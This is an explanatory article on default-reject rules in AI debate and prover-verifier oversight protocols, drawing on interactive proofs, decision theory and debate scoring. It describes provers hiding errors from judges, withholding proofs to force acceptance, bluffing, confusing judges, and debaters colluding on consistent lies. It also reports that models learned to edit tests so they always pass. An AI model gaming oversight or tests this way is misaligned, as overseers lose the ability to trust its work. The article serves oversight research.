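# Default-reject rules and the burden of proof in AI debate and prover-verifier protocols

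## What it means to reject a claim by default

A default-reject rule counts a claim that nobody has established or refuted as a failure by whoever made it. Researchers who work on the oversight of advanced AI study such rules because AI systems increasingly make claims that the people in charge of them cannot check directly. They call the AI that makes the claim the *prover* and the party that accepts or rejects it the *judge* or *verifier*. The judge is a person or a model with less skill or less time than the prover.

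Suppose an AI system submits a change of several thousand lines to a company's software and claims that the change works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses a similar case as motivation. The reviewer has one afternoon. She reads the parts that look risky, runs some tests and finds nothing wrong, but nobody has shown her that the rest is right. If she merges the change, she accepts the claim by default, whereas if she sends it back until the AI shows her more, she rejects it by default. Putting off the decision is in practice also a rejection, because the change stays out in the meantime.

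Her failure to find an error is some evidence that the code works. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely she was to find an error if there was one. In an afternoon of searching, she would probably have missed a flaw that appears only with one version of a library, and an author more capable than she is could have hidden a flaw where she would not look.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a review procedure in which rejection is the default outcome. A person questions a language model about a claim for a limited number of rounds. In each round, the person picks a check, the model supplies what the check needs, and the person carries it out. One failed check ends the review with "reject", and enough passed checks end it with "accept". If the rounds run out first, the output is also "reject". In the paper, "reject" means only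 that the review ended without accepting the claim.

Their example is a conference schedule that a model claims is free of conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule has to meet and checks one at random in each round. If there are 100 requirements, a schedule with a conflict fails any given check with probability at least 1/100, whatever the model replies. For an organizer who tolerates a 5% chance of accepting a bad schedule, their acceptance rule works out at 299 passed checks in a row. An organizer with patience for 50 would reject every schedule, good or bad. (She would do better to read the list of 100 from top to bottom. Random checks save work only where a false claim has to break many requirements at once.)

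### Interactive proofs

The theory behind such procedures dates from 1985, when two groups independently proposed a new notion of proof. In *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*, Babai (1985) called the prover Merlin, who knows everything, and the verifier Arthur, who does not trust him. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff proposed the other version, and gave a full account of it in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989). Merlin sees Arthur's coin tosses, whereas the verifier in the other version may keep its tosses secret. Later work showed that the two systems can prove the same things. Babai and Moran (1988) describe the idea they share, that a proof is more a way of convincing a party that distrusts you than a string of symbols.

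An interactive proof is a conversation of this kind with fixed rules. The prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier has a modest amount, can toss coins, and accepts or rejects at the end. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, gives an example in which Athena claims that nectar from the new jars tastes worse than nectar from the old ones. Zeus has a hundred glasses poured, each from a jar chosen at random, and asks her whether each came from a new or an old jar. She gets all hundred right. If the two kinds tasted the same, the probability of her doing so would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so Zeus can believe her even if he can't taste the difference himself. The randomness is essential because a prover who could predict the questions could prepare the answers in advance.

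Two conditions make a conversation count as a proof. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim gets it accepted, with high probability. *Soundness* means that no prover, whatever its strategy, gets a false claim accepted, except with small probability. Write L for the set of true claims, x for a claim, P for a prover, and γ and δ for the two error rates:

Completeness: ∃P ∀x ∈ L: Pr[verifier accepts x after talking to P] ≥ 1 − γ

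Soundness: ∀P ∀x ∉ L: Pr[verifier accepts x after talking to P] ≤ δ

∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The exact error rates matter little because the verifier can repeat the conversation. Goldreich notes that if a false claim passes one run at most half the time, it passes all k runs with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is below one in a million for twenty runs.

The first symbol in each line matters most because it sets which provers the condition covers. Completeness concerns a single capable prover that follows the rules, while soundness concerns every prover, including those nobody has thought of yet. Goldreich describes a "distrustful attitude" towards the prover and observes that a verifier who trusted the prover would need no proof. Some protocols relax this distrust slightly by guarding only against cheaters with a realistic amount of computing power. *How to Avoid Debate*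 (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) calls these *arguments* and distinguishes them from *proofs*, which hold even against cheaters with unlimited computing power.

Soundness must hold against every prover, including one that sends nothing, so a sound verifier must reject a false claim when the prover is silent. It could accept true claims under the same silence only if it could tell true from false unaided, in which case it wouldn't need a prover. Goldwasser and colleagues note this special case, observing that problems the verifier can solve alone have a valid proof system in which the prover does nothing. For any other problem, the verifier must reject when the prover is silent, even if the claim happens to be true. Requiring soundness therefore commits a designer to rejecting by default.

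### Rejection is not refutation

Suppose Athena had named only 60 glasses correctly. Zeus would have been right to reject her claim, but he could not have concluded that the jars make no difference, since she might have had a cold. Goldwasser and colleagues state explicitly that their definition favors "yes" answers. The verifier must end up accepting a true claim, but the prover does not have to convince anyone that a false claim is false.

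A cleaner example is the number 8,051, which is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller whole numbers. Anyone given the factor 97 can confirm this with one division, since 97 × 83 = 8,051. Someone who gives up after finding that 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 don't divide it has not shown that it is prime. For a 300-digit number, trying divisors could take longer than the age of the universe without settling the question.

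A failed search can still be evidence if the searcher knows how good the search was. Babai and Moran describe a randomized test that looks for a different kind of witness to compositeness. If the number is composite, each run finds a witness more than half the time. The probability that 1,000 independent runs all miss is then less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so if none of them finds a witness, it is quite safe to call the number prime. The code reviewer doesn't know how likely her afternoon of reading was to find a flaw if there was one.

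Settling a question both ways thus takes two kinds of proof, one for "yes" and one for "no", and one can be much harder than the other. Goldreich points out that proving something exists is typically easy, because one can produce it, while proving it does not exist seems hard, because listing every failed attempt takes too long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore build their main results on problems where whichever answer is correct has a proof that a verifier can check in reasonable time with some help from human judgment. On such a problem, an AI that believes the answer is "no" can be told to prove "no", and the judge does not have to infer anything from its failure to prove "yes".

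A prover can fail to prove a true claim, so rejecting a claim by default doesn't show that it is false. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as provers, with a computer program as the verifier, on 100 cases generated so that the claim was always true. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 of them on average, so a verifier that took the other 38 claims as refuted would have been wrong about all of them. In 8 of the 40 cases that required several rounds of questions, Sol understood the problem and found the right method but still failed. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra went from 9 passes in those 40 cases to 14 after it was given practical advice, such as keeping a record of the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission.

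Errors of this kind, called *false rejections*, become more likely as a review gets longer. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail, because the model may answer badly or the person may make a mistake. If the model and the person are each right 99% of the time in each round, the probability that neither errs over 20 rounds is about 67%, so the protocol guarantees an honest prover only about a 67% chance of acceptance.

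When neither side produces anything, the change is rejected if the AI that wrote the code has a duty to persuade, but accepted if the reviewer has a duty to point to an error. Giving the reviewer this duty is natural when the reviewer is a *critic*, another AI rewarded for showing that the claim is wrong, as in the 2018 proposal AI safety via debate. This arrangement is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know there is an error but neither can find it. One party can also have both duties. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the prover's opponent only assigns probabilities to the steps of the prover's argument, and the prover has to point to a probability that is wrong. If neither of them can locate a flaw, the prover loses.

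### Human judgment as an oracle

Classical interactive proofs deal with claims that have a precise mathematical definition, which many of the claims that matter in AI oversight lack. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts a long legal contract. Each passage is correct if a competent person would judge it correct, and there is no formula for that judgment. Having a lawyer read the whole document to produce a single training label would be far too expensive.

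Theorists handle this with a *human-judgment oracle*. They model the person as a black box that answers one small yes-or-no question at a time, and they count how often the protocol consults it. In the software case, a question might be "does the production system run version 2 of this library?", which a reviewer can answer without understanding the whole change. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), an earlier paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, describes how the oracle works in practice. An AI in the protocol consults it by predicting what a person would answer, which takes no human time, while a real person answers the verifier's questions. The number of questions the verifier asks therefore determines the human labor needed in training, however long the AI's own computation runs.

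The model assumes that the person is never wrong, because it defines the oracle's answers as correct. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption and let the person misread a check, but their approach requires an estimate of how often that happens.

### What each side does under a given rule

Completeness and soundness describe what provers can achieve. A trained AI does what earns reward, so a designer also has to ask which behavior a rule rewards. Suppose a prover makes ten claims, six of them true, and only true claims have valid proofs. The judge earns a point for each correct ruling, and the prover earns one for each accepted claim, whether or not it was true.

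| | Prover sends a proof wherever one exists | Prover sends nothing checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts only proved claims | judge 10, prover 6 | judge 4, prover 0 |
| Judge accepts everything | judge 6, prover 10 | judge 6, prover 10 |

A *dominant strategy* is one that is best, or ties for best, whatever the other player does. Sending proofs is dominant for this prover because it earns 6 instead of 0 in the top row and loses nothing in the bottom row. The judge has no dominant strategy, since insisting on proof is better against a prover that sends proofs and worse against one that does not.

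In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits to a strategy first, and the other then chooses its best response. If the judge commits to accepting only proved claims, the prover's best response is to send proofs, and the judge gets all ten rulings right. If the prover can commit first, it does better by sending nothing the judge can check. The judge then knows only that six claims in ten are true, so it accepts everything, and the prover gets 10 points instead of 6. Rejecting by default works here because the judge commits to it, and it would fail if the prover could count on the judge to relent.

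Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, proved a general version of this for learning systems with the same incentives. They compared eight games that differ in who commits first and in when the players see the problem. Every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol only when the verifier commits first, before it sees the particular problem. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to reveal no information, a failure they call "flood-the-zone". If both choose at once, a sound protocol is stable, but so is a state in which the verifier ignores the prover.

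In protocols with two competing AIs, the designer fixes the judge's rule in advance, so the remaining question is which competitor commits first. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a Stackelberg soundness guarantee, in which the prover commits first. For any dishonest prover, some opponent beats it on average, but the opponent's winning strategy depends on the prover. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) offer a protocol in which honest play is dominant for both sides, and they argue that this is much easier to train for. This is plausible because both AIs keep changing during training. A dominant strategy stays right as the opponent changes, whereas a tailored response may have to be relearned.

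### The verdict as a reward

A company that has finished training its model can treat a rejection as a request for more evidence. During training, in the setup of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the verdict also becomes the reward, the number from which the model learns what to do more of. A wrong verdict on one code change therefore affects all the changes the model writes later.

Li and colleagues write that when even slight setup mistakes in software-engineering environments make the rewards faulty, models have often learned to edit the tests so that they always pass, and in some cases went on to behave dishonestly in settings unrelated to coding. Accepting by default also produces faulty rewards, because a change with a well-hidden flaw gets the same reward as a sound one. If the flawed version takes less effort to produce, training favors it.

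Rejecting by default removes that reward, because the model gets credit only for what it can show. But correct work that the model cannot yet defend then gets no more credit than a bluff, and a model trained this way for long enough could learn to stop attempting such work.

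## Setting the default from the cost of each kind of error

Accepting by default and rejecting by default both lead to mistakes. A reviewer who sends back every unresolved code change loses some good work, while one who merges them all lets in some bugs. The better default depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often it would happen.

### The break-even probability

Write c_FA for the cost of a false acceptance, c_FR for the cost of a false rejection, and p for the probability that an unresolved claim is true. Accepting the claim costs (1 − p) × c_FA on average, because it does harm only if the claim is false. Rejecting it costs p × c_FR on average. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

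(1 − p) × c_FA < p × c_FR, or equivalently p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_FR).

If merging a hidden bug does nine times as much harm as rejecting a good change, the reviewer should merge an unresolved change only if she is more than 90% sure that it works. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold drops to 50%.

Some legal theorists read standards of proof this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* entry derives the same inequality for trials. A cost ratio of 9, which gives a threshold of 90%, might suit a criminal case, since many people think it worse to convict an innocent defendant than to acquit a guilty one. A ratio of 1 might suit a civil case. A 90% threshold does not guarantee nine false acquittals for every false conviction, because the actual ratio depends on how strong the evidence is across all the defendants who come to trial.

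Suppose a prover makes 1,000 claims, of which 600 are true and 400 are false. It proves 480 of the true claims but not the other 120. The judge, perhaps with a critic's help, refutes 300 of the false claims but misses the other 100. That leaves 220 unresolved claims, of which 120, or 55%, are true. If accepting a false claim costs 9 and rejecting a true one costs 1, accepting all 220 costs 100 × 9 = 900 and rejecting them all costs 120 × 1 = 120. Rejection is much better, as expected, because 55% is far below the 90% threshold. If both errors cost 1, acceptance is slightly better, with a total cost of 100 rather than 120.

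### The prover adapts to the rule

The calculation treats the 55% as fixed, but it depends partly on the rule. If the judge accepts unresolved claims, training rewards well-hidden errors, so the prover learns to make its false claims harder to refute. In the worst case, all 400 false claims go unrefuted, and the judge is left with 520 unresolved claims, of which only 120, or 23%, are true.

| Treatment of unresolved claims | Loss with costs 9 and 1 | Loss with equal costs |
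|---|---|---|
| Reject | 120 | 120 |
| Accept, before the prover adapts | 900 | 100 |
| Accept, after the prover adapts | 3,600 | 400 |

With equal costs, the default that looked slightly better turns out to be more than three times worse.

Even if the judge noticed the change, the prover could keep her from switching to rejection by also no longer proving its true claims, as it does in the earlier game when it commits first. All 1,000 claims would then be unresolved and 60% of them true, so a judge who weighs both kinds of error equally and applies the break-even rule would keep accepting. She would lose 400, compared with 120 if she had committed to rejecting. The break-even rule is right for a single ruling that doesn't affect anyone's behavior, but a designer choosing a default for training should compare the total losses under each default after the prover has adapted to it.

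*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from drug approval. A company pays $10 million to run a trial, and its drug is approved if it passes. 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones pass. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run one, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs are then ineffective, although the trial is as accurate as before. Cutting the false approval rate to 0.5% makes testing an ineffective drug unprofitable again.

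Stricter rules also deter some companies from submitting effective drugs. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) count an effective drug that is never submitted as a false negative, just like one that the regulator rejects. The AI counterpart is a true claim that the prover has stopped making. Such claims don't appear in a log of rejected claims, so a designer who looks only at the log will underestimate how many false negatives the rule causes.

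Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, modeled a court whose punishments deter harmful acts but also some harmless ones, because the court sometimes punishes the wrong people. In this model, requiring more evidence can, counterintuitively, lower the probability that a punished person did something harmful. This can happen when many people start doing harmless acts they had avoided for fear of mistaken punishment, because the court will still punish a few of them.

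### Repeating a check

A designer can reduce false acceptances by running the same check several times. Soundness limits a false claim's chance of passing each run to δ, whatever the prover does. This limit holds even if the prover has learned from earlier runs, so the chance of passing k runs in a row is at most δᵏ. Hossain and colleagues describe a version of this at the US Food and Drug Administration, which typically asks for two successful trials at the 5% level or one large trial at the 0.5% level. A useless drug would have at most a 1 in 400 chance of passing two independent trials at the 5% level.

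Requiring a claim to pass every time makes true claims more likely to be rejected. At the 80% rate in the example from Bates and colleagues, an effective drug would pass both trials only 64% of the time. The usual remedy is to run the check more times and accept the majority result. Suppose a true claim passes each run with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/3. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of k runs is wrong with probability at most e^(−k/18). For 251 runs, that is less than one in a million for both true and false claims.

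Repeated runs reduce the error rate only to the extent that the judge's mistakes are independent between runs. Suppose a judge accepts one false claim in ten. If she slips at random, so that every false claim has a 10% chance of acceptance each time, requiring her to accept a claim in all three of three runs brings the rate down to 0.1%. But one false claim in ten may contain a kind of error that she never notices, in which case the rate stays at 10% however many runs there are. *Legal Probabilism* gives a similar example of two security cameras pointed at the same spot. If a lookalike walks past, both cameras record him, so the second recording adds almost nothing to the first. Running the same judge model a second time may add just as little.

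An error rate measured from single runs doesn't show whether the judge's errors are random or fixed, but a designer can find out by running the judge twice on claims known to be false. If the judge accepts 10% of them in a single run, about 1% should pass both times if the errors are random, and 10% if they are fixed. The 10% rate applies only to the claims the designer tested. A prover rewarded for acceptance can learn which flaws the judge misses and produce more of them, and a critic trained against the same judge can exploit the same weakness.

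### Letting the prover abstain

A strict check does not deter a prover that loses nothing by failing. The drug company had to pay $10 million for its attempt, but a model in training that earns 1 point for acceptance and 0 for rejection does best by submitting every claim that has any chance of passing. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same argument about tests that mark answers only as right or wrong. On these tests, "I don't know" earns as little as a wrong answer, so guessing is the best policy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

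A third outcome changes the calculation. Let acceptance earn 1, rejection earn −λ, and abstention earn some amount a in between. A claim with probability q of passing earns q − (1 − q)λ on average, so submitting it beats abstaining only if

q > (λ + a) / (1 + λ).

With a = 0, a penalty of 1 makes the prover abstain when its confidence is below 50%, and a penalty of 9 makes it abstain below 90%. The prover is then applying the judge's break-even rule, with λ as the cost ratio. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the question so that a model can adjust to different stakes.

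Under a default-reject rule, however, q is the probability that the prover can convince this judge, which may be far lower than the probability that the claim is true. Suppose a model is 95% sure that its large rewrite of a program is correct but has only a 30% chance of proving it to the reviewer. It also has a one-line fix that it can prove 99% of the time. With λ = 1 and a = 0, the rewrite earns −0.4 on average, and the fix earns 0.98. Training therefore favors one-line fixes. The option to abstain doesn't make the rewrite worth submitting, but it gives the model an alternative to bluffing. A designer who records abstentions separately from rejections can also see where the judge needs more help. Raising a makes bluffing even less attractive, but it also leads the prover to withhold more true claims.

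Trained models follow these payoffs only loosely. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a test in which right answers earned 1, wrong answers earned −1, and the reward for abstaining varied between training runs. When abstaining earned −1, the models answered nearly every question. Raising that reward to −0.9 should have made them abstain only on questions they had less than a 5% chance of answering correctly. Instead, the share of questions they answered dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further, as far as 0, made little difference.

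*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for collapses of this kind. If answering everything loses points on average, training makes the model less likely to answer in general, even on questions it could get right. As the probability of answering approaches zero, the reward signal and the effect of the penalty that normally keeps a model close to its starting point both fade, so almost nothing pushes the model to answer again. In the paper's experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve within the first ten training steps. The average reward rises towards zero as this happens, so the training curve looks like progress. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" early in training. Once the model abstains in every sampled attempt at a question, all the attempts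 earn the same reward and give it nothing to learn from.

Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question during training and state its confidence, with rewards for both correct answers and accurate confidence. The system withholds answers only in deployment, when their confidence falls below a threshold. In their experiments, this increased the number of questions answered while also improving accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates.

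These experiments graded answers against a key. A default-reject protocol may be more prone to collapse, because a prover new to the task can prove very little. Submitting everything would then lose points on average, and Che and colleagues identify this as one of the conditions for collapse.

### A listener who can check only one thing

A judge with little time also has to decide what to check. The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied this choice in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), where the speaker wants a "yes" whether or not it is justified. The speaker knows two facts, and the listener can check only one. In one of their examples, an employer wants to hire a worker with a good average record in two earlier jobs, but has time to interview only one of the former bosses.

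Suppose each of a worker's two jobs has a score from 1 to 5, all 25 combinations are equally likely, and the worker deserves to be hired if the scores add up to at least 7. The best rule is to hire the worker only if they name a job with a score of 5 and the employer's check confirms it. This rule makes five mistakes. It hires workers with scores of (1, 5) and (5, 1), who don't deserve it, and rejects those with (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, 4), who do. Accepting a 4 or better would correct those three rejections but make six mistakes, because it would still hire workers with (1, 5) and (5, 1) and would also hire those with (1, 4), (4, 1), (2, 4) and (4, 2).

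No rule makes fewer than five mistakes, because a judge who checks only part of a claim cannot always tell a true claim from a false one. Consider three workers, with (4, 4), (4, 1) and (1, 4). Whichever job the employer checks for the first worker, she sees a 4. If that is enough to hire him, one of the other two can get hired by making the same claim. The probabilities of a mistake for these three workers must therefore add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein found five such trios that share no workers, so the total is at least five.

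They also proved that there is always a best rule that the listener has no reason to abandon after hearing the speaker. This addresses the worry that a prover might count on the judge to relent. In the hiring example, undeserving workers also claim to have (4, 4), so often that in equilibrium the claim is true only a third of the time, so the employer does no better by checking one of the jobs than by saying "no" at once.

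The best rule can also treat equally informative arguments differently. In Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), *Debates and Decisions*, five equally informative facts bear on a claim, which is true if at least three of them support it. The listener has time to hear only two. If she accepts any two supporting facts, she wrongly accepts the claim in all ten cases where exactly two support it. The best rule for a single speaker numbers the facts and accepts only two from {1, 2, 3} or the pair {4, 5}. Any three supporting facts must include two from one of these groups, so every true claim passes, along with only four of the false cases. This rule accepts facts 1 and 2 but rejects facts 1 and 4, which are just as informative. A listener who only weighed the evidence she heard would treat both pairs the same, so she has to fix the rule in advance.

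Letting an opponent answer one argument with one of its own reduces the mistakes to three. In a 2000 version of the paper, Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a debate that produces no mistakes. The speaker lists three facts as support for a claim, and the opponent wins only by showing that one of them supports the opponent's side. The listener has to check only one fact, and accepts the claim if the opponent can't show this. Accepting by default is safe here because every false list contains an error that the opponent can find and prove. If the opponent couldn't do this, the same rule would accept every false claim.

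## Choosing who has to persuade the judge

The opponent in Glazer and Rubinstein's debate could expose every error, but a designer who adds a second AI to a protocol can't count on it to do the same. The designer therefore has to decide which side loses when the judge can't tell who is right. Designers often make this decision without noticing when they choose a format.

### Three formats and their defaults

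In *consultancy*, one AI argues for one answer, and the judge accepts or rejects it. The judge can apply either default, but nobody is assigned to point out what the consultant left out. Zhang and colleagues summarize earlier experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges did worse under consultancy than under debate, and many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

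In *symmetric debate*, two AIs defend rival answers, and the judge must pick one. The judge can't return "not proven", because rejecting one answer means accepting the other. Suppose two AIs each send the code reviewer a fix for the same bug. She has to merge one even if both are broken, and if she can't follow the dispute, she merges the one that sounded better.

Suppose a judge can settle 70 of 100 disputes correctly and picks whichever side sounds better in the other 30. If the wrong side sounds better in half of those, she accepts 15 wrong answers. Training can push that number towards 30 because it rewards sounding better in those cases. If she could return "not proven" for all 30, she would accept no wrong answers but leave 30 questions open.

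In *proposer-critic debate*, one AI proposes an answer and another looks for flaws in it. The judge rules only on the proposal, so rejecting it doesn't commit her to anything else.

| Format | Result of an unresolved dispute |
|---|---|
| Consultancy | Whatever default the designer sets |
| Symmetric debate | The more persuasive answer wins |
| Proposer-critic, critic must establish an error | The proposal is accepted |
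| Proposer-critic, proposer must answer each objection | The proposal is rejected |

### The 2018 debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed symmetric debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two AIs each give an answer, possibly the same one, and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

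The judge needs little knowledge because the debate follows only one line of argument, down to a point she can check. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. Bob asks her to split the total, and she claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first number is right, so Bob disputes the second. She splits it into two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the count for 8 to 11. She then claims one prime in {8, 9} and one in {10, 11}. Bob disputes the first pair, and Alice claims that 9 is prime. The judge divides 9 by 3 and rules for Bob. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes below 2³⁰⁰ takes 300 rounds and ends with a single number to test.

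Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to describe how far this can go. They replaced the human with a program H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. If one AI supplies an answer x to a question q, H can settle questions of the form "is there an x that passes the check?" This class of problems is called NP. If a second AI can reply with y, H can settle questions of the form

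∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1,

where Alice picks x and wins if no reply from Bob makes H output 0. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question, the debate covers *PSPACE*, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding the best move in a board game with a limited number of turns is one such problem.

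The proof is short because mathematicians already knew that every PSPACE problem can be written as such a chain. Alice chooses the "there is" values, Bob chooses the "for every" values, and H checks the result. With perfect play, Alice always wins if the statement is true and Bob always wins if it is false, so the debate doesn't need a "not proven" outcome.

Perfect play is a strong assumption, since the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the error. A weaker Bob might know that the total is wrong but not where the error is, which is how obfuscated arguments arise. The theorem also assumes that the judge never gets the final check wrong. For debates with real people and AI systems, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments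 can show where it holds.

Their own small experiment used a program that identified a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, the program was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% if it didn't. This is a good reason to make a prover state its claim before the questioning starts. Neither player could lie about a pixel, though, so the experiment tested misleading selection of evidence rather than false statements.

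### How much of a debate the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out the smallest number of bits a judge must read to rule correctly. Suppose Alice claims that a computation outputs 0. She writes down the result of every *gate*, an operation that turns two bits into one. Bob then names one gate whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its result and its two inputs. For a computation with a million gates, the gate's number takes 20 bits, and the result and inputs take 3.

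The same trick works on the judge's own program. Alice writes out every step the judge would have taken, and Bob names a wrong one. The paper proves that the problems a judge can decide by reading on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a fixed piece of advice for each input length. A judge can't read much less than this, because any problem whose answer depends on every input bit requires reading at least about log n bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read saves only a few bits.

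The judge reads so little because she takes the rest on trust. If Bob names a gate that turns out to be correct, Alice wins, even if there are errors elsewhere. This accept-by-default rule is safe only if Bob can find a wrong gate whenever there is one. The theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open the case of limited debaters. The 23 bits are therefore only what the judge reads to rule on an objection, and finding the objection may take far more work.

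### Adding a "not proven" outcome

Some questions have no answer that anyone can establish. In a discussion of his essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski gives the example of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Even if "fish" is true, no argument could show it. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the best answer in such a case is that the evidence doesn't settle the question. An opponent who disagrees can try to give a better answer but will fail.

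Irving and colleagues similarly suggested rewarding a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if it successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Suppose the debaters are arguing about who would win a board game and have 100 moves to show it. Alice says that 100 moves are not enough. She then plays to delay the end while Bob plays to win quickly, and if he wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. Without a test like this, both debaters could plead ignorance on every question. Designers would notice constant pleas of ignorance, but they might miss a few unjustified ones.

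Letting the judge return "not proven" on her own initiative changes the debaters' incentives. Suppose a proposer scores 1 if the judge accepts its claim, −1 if the critic refutes it, and v if the claim is unresolved, and the critic scores the opposite in each case. A proposer about to be refuted can confuse the judge into returning "not proven" and score v instead of −1, a gain of 1 + v. A critic about to lose to a true claim can do the same and score −v instead of −1, a gain of 1 − v.

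| Treatment of an unresolved claim | v | Proposer's gain from confusion | Critic's gain from confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Draw | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The two gains always add up to 2. As long as one side wins whenever the other loses, a designer can move the incentive to confuse the judge from one side to the other but can't remove it. Rejecting by default takes that incentive away from the prover, which is what a designer worried about false acceptances wants, but it gives the critic a reason to block true claims by making the dispute hard to follow.

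Making both sides lose when the judge is confused would remove both gains. Vojtech Kovarik, whom Demski quotes in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, argues against this because it can also silence honest critics. Suppose a critic has an even chance of winning and notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Raising it would confuse the judge 10% of the time and otherwise increase the critic's chance of winning to 55%. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and confusion 0, raising the flaw scores 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.09 on average, compared with 0 for keeping quiet. If both sides score −1 when the judge is confused, the average for raising the flaw falls to 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01, so the critic keeps quiet.

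Irving and colleagues also warn against rewarding both debaters when they seem honest. Nobody has a definition of honesty to check their statements against, so the debaters could learn to agree on consistent lies.

### Charging more for a defeated claim

Demski also proposed unequal stakes, but in a different form. One AI makes a proposal, and the two AIs then take turns, with the judge ruling after each turn. An AI earns 1 point for an objection that seems to defeat the previous argument, and its opponent loses 2. Conceding earns 0. Points add up over the whole debate, which can stop at random after any turn.

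In Demski's example, a person asks how to spend $100. The first AI suggests a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests donuts for the office. The judge agrees, so the second AI earns 1 and the first loses 2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The judge agrees again and the second AI concedes, so both finish with −1.

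The larger penalty is meant to stop a losing AI from bluffing. Suppose a false objection convinces the judge, but the opponent will defeat it with probability r. With a penalty of 1, the bluff is worth 1 − r on average, which is better than conceding unless defeat is certain. With a penalty of 2, it is worth 1 − 2r, so an AI does better to concede if r is above one half. If both AIs expect false objections to fail that often, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by being dishonest while the other stays honest.

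The same penalty also applies to honest objections. If the first AI lies and the second can expose the lie, the first may still convince the judge with a misleading reply. If the probability of this is 60%, the honest objection has an expected value of 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, so the second AI concedes and leaves the lie unchallenged. Shah raised this problem in the comments, and Demski agreed that it was serious.

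Shah also argued that no scoring rule could fix the worst case, in which every argument, honest or not, has a reply that convinces the judge. Nothing in the game would then distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones, so honesty couldn't be the only equilibrium. If honest arguments do eventually leave the other side with no convincing reply, and the debate is long enough to reach that point, the honest side wins under ordinary win-or-lose scoring too. Demski added a note to the essay conceding that it gave little reason to prefer the unequal payoffs. Demski's fallback was that convincing lies might exist but be harder to find in training than honest replies. That would help, but Demski thought it would be hard to become confident of it.

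The judge also can't tell from a concession whether a claim is true. An AI that concedes immediately may be doing so because the claim is true, as at the honest equilibrium, or to avoid the risk of being defeated by a false one. Accepting uncontested claims would therefore let in lies, and rejecting them would exclude true claims as well. Debates that end immediately also give the AIs little practice in exposing lies. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could follow, in which both debaters become honest and lose the ability to refute lies, until one starts lying again and wins.

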